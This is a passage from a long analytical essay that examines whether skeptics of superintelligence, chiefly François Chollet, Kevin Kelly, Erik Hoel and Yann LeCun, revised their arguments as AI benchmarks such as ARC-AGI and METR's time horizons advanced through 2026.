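The design of the puzzles follows the formula. To keep priors equal, they rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, an early grasp of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, to keep experience low. To make generalisation difficult, every puzzle is supposed to be new to both the machine and its builders, so Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private.

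For several years the results supported his argument. He ran a contest in 2020, around the time OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. It scored zero on the public puzzles. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of over a million dollars for progress on ARC. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described showing a puzzle to some experienced AI researchers, who told him that of course an LLM could solve it. He put a screenshot into ChatGPT, which got it wrong.

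Believers in scaling, the strategy of making models bigger and training them on more data, expected ARC to be easy for LLMs, while Chollet expected it to be hard. His programme made a novel prediction that came true, which counts in its favour under Lakatos's test.

### What would change his mind?

Patel asked what an AI would have to do to convince Chollet that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet wanted to see many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new. So far, he argued, LLMs only retrieved stored patterns. They could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by three or five places, because examples of those shifts are common on the internet, but not one shifted by nine.

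As a counterexample, Patel cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet said he "would assume" that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. He might have been right, but he offered no evidence, and the same explanation could be given for any success. Patel complained that whenever a model dealt with something new, Chollet called it interpolation, or filling in between known examples. Chollet answered that interpolation wasn't enough to deal with every kind of novelty, since "if it were, then LLMs would be AGI". His answer is uncomfortably close to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a general claim by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples.

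That charge doesn't apply to Chollet, because he used ARC to commit himself to a specific result. He said that if Patel were right, LLMs would do well on puzzles that children can solve, and he was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach 80 per cent within a year. If one did, he told Patel, we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, provided that its builders hadn't trained it on material that anticipated the test.

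Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on a set of ARC puzzles that its developers hadn't seen, though the computing was extremely expensive. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, which the 2019 rules allowed. Chollet could fairly say that o3 wasn't the kind of LLM he had doubted, because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. But Patel had told him that optimists expected companies to add this by rewarding models for reasoning that led to correct answers, and thought it would be fairly straightforward. Chollet had called it "the very hard and unobvious part", but the optimists turned out to be right about that.

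Scores on ARC have kept rising. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. The second version, from 2025, used harder puzzles of the same type, and the best systems' scores rose from almost zero to well over 50 per cent within about a year.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It puts the test-taker into unfamiliar interactive environments instead of presenting grids to fill in. According to Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), it is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns and adapts in them. Humans can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best of the leading models that spring scored 0.5 per cent. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent.

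OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on 3 September 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and, among other things, controls what information the model retains. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, while the other uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to its own model. The foundation compares models by their standard-harness scores, which rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September.

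In 2019 Chollet raised the question of how much of a system's success belongs to its developers, and the answer determines which figure better reflects Astra's intelligence. When Patel asked him what would count as cheating on the original ARC, Chollet said it was acceptable to give a model a tool for running its own code, but not to train it on millions of puzzles in the hope that some would match the test. General help with memory seems more like the code tool. If so, the higher score is legitimate, though it measures the model and the harness together.

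OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet was similarly cautious in 2024, when he told Patel that a system that solved ARC without tricks wouldn't necessarily be AGI but would probably be "a huge milestone" on the way. He had also announced a second version because the first had flaws, so it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing new versions to avoid admitting defeat.

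But each success weakens his argument. In 2024 he explained the low scores by saying that LLMs can't adapt to anything new. Systems built on language models now score highly on three tests that he designed to require adaptation. Either these systems adapt to some extent, or the tests measure something else, in which case the low scores never supported his explanation.

### From whether to how

Since 2024 Chollet has mostly argued about which method will produce AGI. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a summary of his August 2024 conference talk, reports that he attributed some of LLMs' apparent progress to superficial and brittle fixes. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that simply making models larger has run its course, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions. He left Google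 to start an AI company, and the title of his March 2026 Lightcone interview describes him as building "a new path to AGI".

This is a different dispute from the one he started in 2017. Someone who expects AGI to come from a new method can believe in an intelligence explosion or not, and so can someone who expects it to come from scaling. If Chollet is right that LLMs are a dead end, we learn something about when a general machine will arrive and who will build it, but not about what it could do once it existed.

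His language has also changed. "We have general intelligence", he told Patel, which he defined as the ability to approach "any problem, any skill" and quickly master it using very little data. Taken literally, this goes further than the "limited sense" of 2019 and contradicts the theorem he had once relied on. He was speaking off the cuff, so it is fairer to assume that he meant any problem a person might meet. Even that reading contradicts his earlier claim that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He narrowed that claim in 2019 and had in effect withdrawn it by 2024.

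Two other remarks Chollet made in 2024 challenge what remained of his 2017 essay. When Patel asked why some people are more intelligent than others, Chollet replied that the differences are "mostly genetic". He said that no amount of training data would turn someone who isn't very intelligent into Einstein, and that this showed "you need a better algorithm". The evidence doesn't fully support that inference, since studies of heredity compare people raised in existing conditions and can't be used to predict the effects of training nobody has tried. But if he is right, most people's brains are the bottleneck, at least for doing what Einstein did. In 2019 he had told Fridman that very smart people's brains don't hold them back. Both statements can be true only if brains matter a great deal up to a certain level and then stop mattering, and he has given no reason to think any human has reached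 that level.

Chollet's second remark was that AI research progressed faster around 2015, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions. He blamed OpenAI for setting AGI back by five to ten years, partly by drawing everyone into working on LLMs and partly by ending the open publication of leading research. If he is right, AI research has been short of good ideas rather than workers or money. In 2017 he claimed that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but good ideas come from brains, and a machine that was better at producing them would ease that shortage. He hasn't withdrawn the 2017 claim or answered the objection to it.

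The system he wants to build makes the problem worse. He told Patel that the way forward was to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples. Search alone is far too slow, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. So one neural network would suggest promising next steps and another would judge how the search was going, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose which moves to analyse. AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky had cited against him in 2017, works in much the same way.

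If Chollet succeeds, he will have a machine that learns new tasks from very little data and writes programs to solve them. AI systems are themselves programs, so designing a better one would be an obvious task to give it. Patel questioned him about AGI for most of an hour and a half, but neither of them discussed what would happen next. The answer we have is from the 2019 interview, where he said that some other part of the system would become the bottleneck.

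## Did Kevin Kelly change his argument after 2017?

Kelly has mostly repeated his 2017 argument, though he now talks about "smart" machines in ways that are inconsistent with it. His later views are less well documented than Chollet's. He has published no test or formal definition and seldom names a critic, so we have to piece together his views from blog posts and interviews.

### Before the essay

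Much of that essay restated earlier arguments. The argument against thinkism dates from 2008, and Kelly was attacking the singularity before then. In "The Singularity Is Always Near", a 2006 blog post, he argued that people who see a turning point ahead are misreading an exponential curve. If something doubles every year, it will grow about a thousandfold over the next ten years whichever year you start from, so the steep part always seems to be just ahead. He still held this view eight years later, according to the Long Now Foundation (2014), which reported a talk in which he said that the singularity would never occur as an event and "will always be near".

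Kelly was right about exponential curves, but Good's intelligence explosion is steeper than that. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit within two years. Unlike an exponential curve, this one reaches infinity at a definite date. No real process could follow it all the way, but Kelly's argument gives no reason to think that AI couldn't follow it for a while.

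Other parts of the essay were more recent. In an October 2014 article for *Wired*, Kelly preferred focused, specialised "smartness" to general intelligence and called the alien way AIs think their chief virtue. His list of possible minds came from his 2016 book *The Inevitable*, and he introduced it in The Technium as a list of minds "superior to us in some way". Only the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing seems to have been new in 2017.

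### Sam Harris and the chess players

Two months after the essay appeared, Kelly talked to Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer he had listed among the people worried about AI, on the Waking Up podcast episode *Landscapes of Mind* (2017). Erik Hoel wrote in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that the conversation dealt with the same issues as the essay. Harris had argued in a 2016 TED talk that we will eventually build superintelligent machines if intelligence is a matter of processing information, we keep improving our machines, and humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. Kelly's fourth claim disputes the last of these premises.

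In *Intelligence, aliens, and self-improvement*, Boris Smus noted a disagreement about chess that interested him as a listener. Kelly had written in the *Wired* article that the best chess player alive was a "centaur", a team of humans and several programs. Harris predicted that computers alone would eventually beat such teams, because "the ape will just be adding noise". Smus thought Harris had given no support for this.

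Harris was probably right. Players of correspondence chess are allowed to consult chess programs for days over each move, and almost every game in their world championship now ends in a draw, so whatever the human adds is rarely enough to win. Kelly promised in his essay that new minds would work with ours to solve problems that neither could solve alone, which requires the human to contribute something. In chess, machines began as a different kind of player and became better than people. People may have more to contribute in science or business, and for much longer.

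Smus recorded no concession by Kelly, but one listener's list of favourite moments is weak evidence that Kelly made none. We therefore can't conclude much from the conversation about whether he accepted the criticism.

### What happened to the five claims

Kelly repeated claim 1 in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, an interview from about 2018, where he called the idea of machines smarter than humans "a meaningless thing". He repeated the reasoning behind it in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted in August 2025. He wrote that intelligence is "not a ladder" and that AIs can go beyond humans the way whales do. Neither statement addresses Felten's point that one mind can beat another on every dimension.

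Byron Reese, who interviewed Kelly for Voices in AI, asked him why taking an antibiotic isn't genocide if bacteria are as evolved as we are. Kelly replied that some animals are more complex than others and make more difference in the world. He said a gorilla has "much more agency" than a little fish, and so has more rights. In 2017 he had said that we can't measure complexity well enough to compare a cucumber with a Boeing 747, and had given this as a reason why we can't rank minds by smartness either. Yet he was now ranking animals by their power to change things, which is close to the ranking Russell cared about when he said that chimpanzees survive only because we allow it. People who fear superintelligence could replace "smarter" with Kelly's word "agency" and keep most of their argument.

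By 2026 Kelly himself was using "smarter" freely. That autumn, in The Technium's *Slop Style* and nearby posts, he wrote that the most reliable way to make AIs smarter is to make them bigger, that some future AIs might be only as smart as an insect, and that no single AI will ever be "as smart as all AIs together". The last comparison is one of dominance, since all AIs together can do whatever any one of them can. According to RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated copy of the blog's feed, he also bet against the writer Craig Mod, who expected robots to play basketball better than humans soon. Basketball takes many separate skills, as centre field does, yet both men evidently thought "better than humans" was clear enough to bet on.

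Blog posts are informal, and Kelly may regard "smarter" as harmless shorthand. If so, he should allow his opponents the same shorthand.

Kelly defended claim 2 in Voices in AI by comparing a general-purpose intelligence to a general-purpose organism, an idea he thought equally misguided. He also predicted that AIs would specialise as cameras had. First there was one kind of camera, then separate kinds for high-speed, underwater and infrared use, and eventually one that did all three. But that last camera is less specialised than the three before it, at least in the number of jobs it can do, and most people now carry a phone that has replaced several devices.

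In 2017 Kelly predicted hundreds of new kinds of AI, "none that will be general purpose". In October 2026 he described the leading models in The Technium as "generalists hitting the average in the middle of the mainstream", and his vision of the world in fifty years includes "general purpose everyday AIs" that run companies' back offices. He also marvelled at agents that turn scientific papers into music videos. He counted five kinds of expertise in the task, from understanding the science to writing the lyrics, and called it "a job for a superhuman". He has therefore narrowed claim 2 from "there won't be general-purpose AIs" to something like "general-purpose AIs will be mediocre", without saying so.

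His third claim, about the cost of human-like thought, rested on the idea that a mind depends on the material it runs on, which he repeated in about 2018. But in The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* he proposed that knowledge reasoning, a sense of the world, and continuous memory and learning could together make "something like a human intelligence", without saying that it would need living tissue. He need not be contradicting himself, because "something like" is vague.

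Kelly has said little since 2017 about whether intelligence has a limit close to the human level. He came closest when he told Voices in AI that AI research is like climbing a mountain that turns out to be higher with every step. He meant that we keep finding out how much we don't understand, but the comparison hardly supports his suggestion that human intelligence might already be at the limit.

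Only claim 5 gained a new argument. Kelly had argued that experiments are slow, and in the memo he argued instead that adoption is slow. He recalled that companies couldn't install electric motors and telephones without redesigning their buildings and their management, and he estimated that organisations would need five to ten years to absorb existing AI even if nobody improved it further. This is a good reason to expect a delay between an invention and its economic effect, but a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory that builds an AI can use it for its own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise.

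| Claim | Outcome | When and where |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Smarter than humans" is meaningless | Repeated | About 2018, Voices in AI; November 2024, The Technium |
| 2. No mind is general-purpose | Repeated, then narrowed | About 2018, Voices in AI; October 2026, The Technium |
| 3. Cost will limit the emulation of human thought | Repeated in part | About 2018, Voices in AI |
| 4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite | Left unanswered | |
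| 5. Progress needs more than intelligence | Given new evidence | November 2024, The Technium |

None of the five can be considered withdrawn. In July 2026 Kelly recommended a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec and, according to a copy on RSS Parrot, credited him with a "correct prediction" that AGI would arrive in 2028. But he added that Moravec was "both right and wrong", and one line in a list of links, about a date still two years away, is too little to prove that Kelly changed his mind.

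He did revise his view of what AI can do. In about 2018 he said that all the impressive AI of the previous five years had synthesised only one type of cognition, perception. In the 2024 memo he wrote that researchers trying to build translation software were "completely surprised" when bits of reasoning emerged from it, and in The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?* he found the models' creative abilities hard to explain. He seems less troubled by this than he should be, because if the types of cognition are as separate as he suggests, a system trained only to predict text should not have picked up several of them at once.

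### Is AI improving exponentially?

Kelly's most testable statement in 2017 was that there was "zero evidence" of AI increasing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". He said in The Technium that evidence would have to show AI doubling in power at some regular interval, and that none of the several experts he asked could give him an example. Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion. But Kurzweil added that he was still comfortable with 2029 as his date for machines to match the neocortex, the part of the brain we use for most of our thinking.

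The best candidate for the missing evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI attempt the same tasks. AIs usually succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. If a model has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 0.74, it will complete about 37 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and it will reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 37 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks.

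METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise, or nearly six doublings in 29 months. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. METR changed its method in March 2026, which cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's figure fell by 20 per cent, the rise from GPT-4 would still be 49-fold.

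This trend passes the test that Kelly set. He had denied that AIs were getting twice as smart even every ten years, but this measure of performance doubles several times in three years. He was right about the evidence available to him in 2017, because METR's series starts with models from 2019. But METR published the trend in March 2025, estimating a doubling time of about seven months. Kelly posted his memo five months later and said that it still held up, including its statement that there had been "no exponential increase in artificial intelligence". He may not have known about METR's work, but he repeated the claim without answering the best evidence against it.

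He could reasonably object that the length of a task doesn't measure intelligence. A two-hour task may need no more insight than a one-hour task, just more patience and fewer mistakes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a computer usually has to be able to score the result. In spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so we don't know whether the newest models still follow the trend.

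Whether growth is exponential also depends on the unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so a model gets credit for doing well on hard tests even if it never took the easy ones. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. The index has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that one model is twice as capable as another, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

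Between those two models, the index rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled almost six times, which is about four points per doubling. The same progress looks like a fairly straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential curve on METR's. Kelly was therefore wrong to treat Kurzweil's steady levels as the opposite of exponential growth in what machines can do, since the two are compatible if each level doubles the length of the tasks machines can manage.

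The argument from units also works against Kelly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can rank minds on a line. Kelly thinks we can't, so he ought to say that the growth rate of intelligence is undefined. Instead he wrote in The Technium that its increase has been "very slow", partly because we lack good measurements, but a lack of measurements doesn't slow growth.

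His strongest remaining point is that companies have achieved this progress by using exponentially growing amounts of computing and data. If they can't keep increasing their spending, the time horizon may stop doubling so fast. But in 2024 he said that inputs were the *only* exponential trend, and two years later he reported in The Technium that the computing needed for a given capability also falls exponentially. He wrote that it halves roughly every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of about 23 in three years. Adding in cheaper chips, he estimated that the cost halves every six or seven months. He used these figures to predict that people will soon own a powerful AI, but he didn't connect them with his earlier claim.

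### Do abilities rise together?

Epoch's index gives each model a single number, but its method would do so even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. To find out whether one number is enough, researchers check how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. With ten unrelated tests, the best single factor explains only about 10 per cent of the variation. If all ten correlate with one another at 0.72, as the two halves of the SAT do, it explains about 75 per cent.

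*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to about 100 language models and found that one factor explained roughly 80 per cent of the variation. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) reached a conclusion closer to Kelly's. It studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which it called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the scores better than one. Epoch found a strong general factor and a weaker second pattern. It named the second pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on tasks with many steps, and worse on mathematics and images, than their overall level would suggest.

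So language models' abilities have several dimensions, as Kelly says, but these mostly rise together, as Alexander says. This may be because newer models tend to be built with more computing power and data, which could raise many unrelated abilities at once, much as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age among children aged four to fourteen. If that is the explanation, "smarter" is still a useful word for comparing models, but we can't assume that a model that taught itself to program better would also become a better scientist.

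The common factor also compares models only with one another, and comparisons with people fit Kelly's view better. The models that did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were already far ahead of most people at programming. METR found in 2025 that models' time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. Models can therefore be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, even if they can be ranked against one another on a single scale.

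These gaps may not last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months, and METR found that horizons were growing quickly in most of the areas it studied, including some where they were short. Machines may therefore overtake us in one dimension after another, as Felten expected.

### Generalists against specialists

Kelly wrote in 2017 that a general-purpose unit can't outperform specialised ones. One case against this claim comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics. They earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. The next year, a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, earned 35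 points and a gold-medal score. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session.

The comparison isn't perfect because the problems were different and Google had given that version of Gemini extra training in mathematics. But the model still wrote prose and answered questions about history, and about nine in ten of the human contestants missed gold. A generalist that "hits the average" shouldn't be able to outscore most of them.

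Chess supports Kelly. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs AI competitions, held a chess tournament for general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, guessed o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Stockfish, a free program that only plays chess, is rated over 3,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player 2,000 points behind should score about one point in 100,000 games. The ratings come from different pools of players, and language models have improved since, but the gap is enormous. Stockfish also needs only an ordinary laptop.

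A language model can close the gap at once by running the chess engine Stockfish and copying its moves. Kelly could say that this involves two minds, a generalist and a specialist, which is how he imagines the future. In his October 2026 post on swarms, he described countless AIs that rely on one another until it is "hard to determine where one mind starts and another ends". That makes his 2017 prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" much harder to defend, because whether it comes true may depend on how we count the entities. He expects the swarm to include the most powerful models of its time, to have abilities that none of its members has, and to be beyond the control of any company or government. Such a swarm could outperform people at nearly everything, and Good's argument would apply to it as well as to a single machine.

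## Did later advocates of the argument answer the objections?

Other researchers have defended the same idea, some of them knowing the main objections. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, an early defender, published "Superintelligence is a free lunch" in July 2017, three months after Kelly's essay. He later republished it in The Intrinsic Perspective with updates and a note on how his views had changed.

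### Hoel's trade-offs

Hoel thought Kelly's five claims all come from one picture of intelligence. People who expect superintelligence, he wrote, imagine a single dial that runs from rocks up to something like a god. He preferred an evolutionary picture, in which each intelligence fits a small part of the space of possible problems, as each species fits its niche. His argument goes roughly like this:

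1. Whatever makes a system better at some problems makes it worse at others.
2. A superintelligence would have to excel at all of them.
3. Therefore nobody can build one.

Unlike Kelly, who called the idea meaningless, he accepted that Legg and Hutter's measure describes what a superintelligence would be, but said that one was impossible. This position is clearer than Kelly's because a machine could prove it wrong.

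Hoel took his trade-off from the no-free-lunch theorem, but he conceded that the theorem covers every possible problem without considering how likely each one is. Yudkowsky and Aaronson would find the same weakness in Chollet's essay later that year. So Hoel set the mathematics aside and proposed a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering. He illustrated it with a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than any creature living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

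This avoids the objection about equal weighting, but Hoel no longer has a proof. The theorem guarantees that losses cancel gains, whereas Hoel wrote that a mutation which helps in one environment will "often, perhaps always" hurt in others. His examples support the claim that this happens often, but his conclusion requires that it always happ, which they don't establish.

He added that the principle applies more strongly when likely environments are more diverse. But real problems can be diverse and still have a lot in common, which is why the same arithmetic works for tides, taxes and bridges. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar reply to people who use the theorem to defend how science works now.

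Even if Hoel is right that trade-offs are unavoidable, they only apply to a system that is already doing as well as it can. Imagine that a machine can reach any pair of scores for chess and writing whose squares add up to no more than 10,000. A machine with 60 for chess and 80 for writing is at the limit, so it can't improve at one without getting worse at the other. A human with 30 and 40 is far inside the limit, and the machine scores twice as high on both. A reader of Hoel's essay made the same point by observing that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

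Hoel also argued against a stronger claim than his opponents make. He doubted that one brain could play perfect Go, tell funny stories, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. But a superintelligence would only have to play Go better than we do, not perfectly. It also wouldn't have to be one brain in Hoel's sense. Hoel, whose doctoral work was on how to measure when a system breaks down into subsystems, argued that no *integrated* system could do everything perfectly. A swarm of specialised programs, like the one Kelly imagines, could be just as worrying.

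Humans are also a problem for the superorganism analogy. Ships and submarines let us kill whales and visit deep-sea vents, although our bodies are suited to neither. We can't multiply as fast as bacteria, but intelligence has let us avoid many of the trade-offs that limit other animals.

In his closing note, Hoel admitted that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without the switching between modules that he had described. He expected to see "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime, but still thought that true superintelligence was impossible. This large concession makes his conclusion harder to defend. If trade-offs allow a machine to match us across everything we do, they would have to start limiting it just above the human level to prevent superintelligence. Hoel gave no reason to expect the limit to be there.

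### LeCun, Hassabis and Musk

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called our sense that our intelligence is general an illusion. As an example, he said humans are terrible at chess compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

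Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, they could therefore learn anything computable. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. LeCun considered the dispute largely semantic.

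Hassabis claimed too much. An old home computer with extra memory can run any program, but being able to run any program is very different from being able to find the right one. His claim about learning is false if we take it literally. For any machine that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can write a program that runs a copy of the machine and prints the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the machine gets every digit wrong however much time and memory it has.

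People are unlikely to meet many problems built around a perfect copy of their own mind, so this limit has little practical importance. Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that people have a wide range of real abilities, which is all that general intelligence requires.

LeCun had given a fuller version of his argument in an earlier interview with Lex Fridman, *Yann LeCun* (AI Podcast). He treated the million nerve fibres from one eye as switches, each on or off, and asked how many ways there are to sort the resulting patterns into "yes" and "no". Three switches give 8 patterns and 256 ways to sort them, while five give 32 patterns and over four billion ways. For a million switches, the number of ways is 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny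 fraction of these, so LeCun concluded that we are "ridiculously specialized".

But this argument counts every sorting rule equally, just as the no-free-lunch proof in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) does, so nearly all the rules it counts have no pattern. LeCun compared what we can't perceive to the motion of molecules in a gas, which we know only as heat. No computer could handle more than a tiny fraction of these rules either, so the argument doesn't show that humans are narrow compared with anything anyone could build.

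He gave Fridman a more convincing example of specialisation. If a surgeon scrambled the fibres of a baby's optic nerve, the child would never learn to see as well as we do, because the visual cortex is wired for signals from neighbouring points in the world to arrive close together. This is probably true of the visual cortex, but an adult who received the scrambled signals as data could use a computer to work out much of the original layout, since neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. We can often use reasoning to solve a problem that one specialised part of the brain can't.

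### Superhuman but not general

Two months after the exchange with Hassabis, LeCun and three co-authors presented the argument formally. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, took five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
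3. Researchers and companies don't agree about what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of AGI are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead.

They expected the last of these to favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom they describe as the peak of human adaptation to chess. They conclude that he is "not objectively good at chess", only good for a human, because ordinary computers beat him easily. This confuses how well we do something with how many things we can do. Usain Bolt is slower than a car, but his legs are more versatile than wheels because he can also climb stairs and swim. Carlsen's defeats by computers show that humans don't reach a very high level at chess.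 But people can learn the game even though nothing in our evolution prepared us for it, and that is evidence for generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues then use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that include every computable task. They restate it as a claim about energy: a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks gives each almost none. But the theorem isn't about energy, and they assume that each task needs its own share. A child who learns to add can do any of infinitely many sums without learning each one separately.

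Later they acknowledge that related tasks can help one another, but warn of "negative transfer", where training on one task harms performance on another. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but they make an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself, and such a system could do both. It could also exceed humans at everything, so their advice doesn't rule out superintelligence.

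They also treat Chollet unfairly when they call his description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. We often use "general" in a limited sense. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but provides only medical care.

The paper prints the objection by Hassabis and Musk and answers it, engaging with critics more than Kelly or Chollet did in public. It argues that even if human brains are approximately Turing machines, we have limited time, memory and attention, so we can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". It adds that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

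This is a good reply to what Hassabis literally said, because an ability that would take longer than the age of the universe to use is of little use. But it doesn't show that humans aren't general in the ordinary sense, because "a tiny sliver of possible problems" again counts all problems equally. Every physical machine has limited time and memory, including any future SAI, so by this standard SAI would be as narrow as we are. We are also more aware of our limits than the paper suggests. It mentions echolocation as something humans can't do well, but people noticed that limit and built sonar.

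*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws a more accurate conclusion from the theorem, that a learner is general only over some stated range of tasks. Chollet reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this limit as a reason to abandon generality, and then choose a set of tasks themselves.

They define SAI as an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. In some ways this is more demanding than the usual definition of superintelligence, because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions. (The version in the paper's abstract is milder and covers only "anything important".) An SAI has to be able to learn each task, but it need not start with the skill or far exceed us. That difference would hardly matter if it learned quickly. Designing AI systems is a task that humans do, so an SAI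 could learn to do it better than we can, which is the starting point of Good's argument.

Their preferred measure, the speed of learning new tasks, still depends on which tasks we choose and how we combine the results. Suppose one system learns each of ten tasks in an hour, while another learns nine of them in a minute each but needs 30 days for the tenth. The first is faster on average, at one hour per task against about 72, but the second is 60 times faster on nine of the ten. The paper says researchers should define usefulness separately, so it leaves this weighting problem unsolved.

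Like Chollet's recent work, much of the paper is about which method will succeed rather than what a superhuman machine could do. It argues that language models are brittle because their errors accumulate. If each word has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and a single mistake ruins the answer, a 1,000-word answer has about one chance in 23,000 of being right. The calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Models that win medals with long mathematical proofs must make far fewer errors than that or correct some of them.

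The paper seems to have attracted little formal criticism so far. A blog post, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026), agrees that human intelligence is specialised and that AGI lacks a good definition, but disagrees with the paper about specialisation.

The complaint about words is much older than the paper. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that LeCun, at a conference in Paris, called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed that LeCun also expected machines to surpass us in every domain where humans are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI. Another thought the reasonable version of his view was purely a complaint about terminology.

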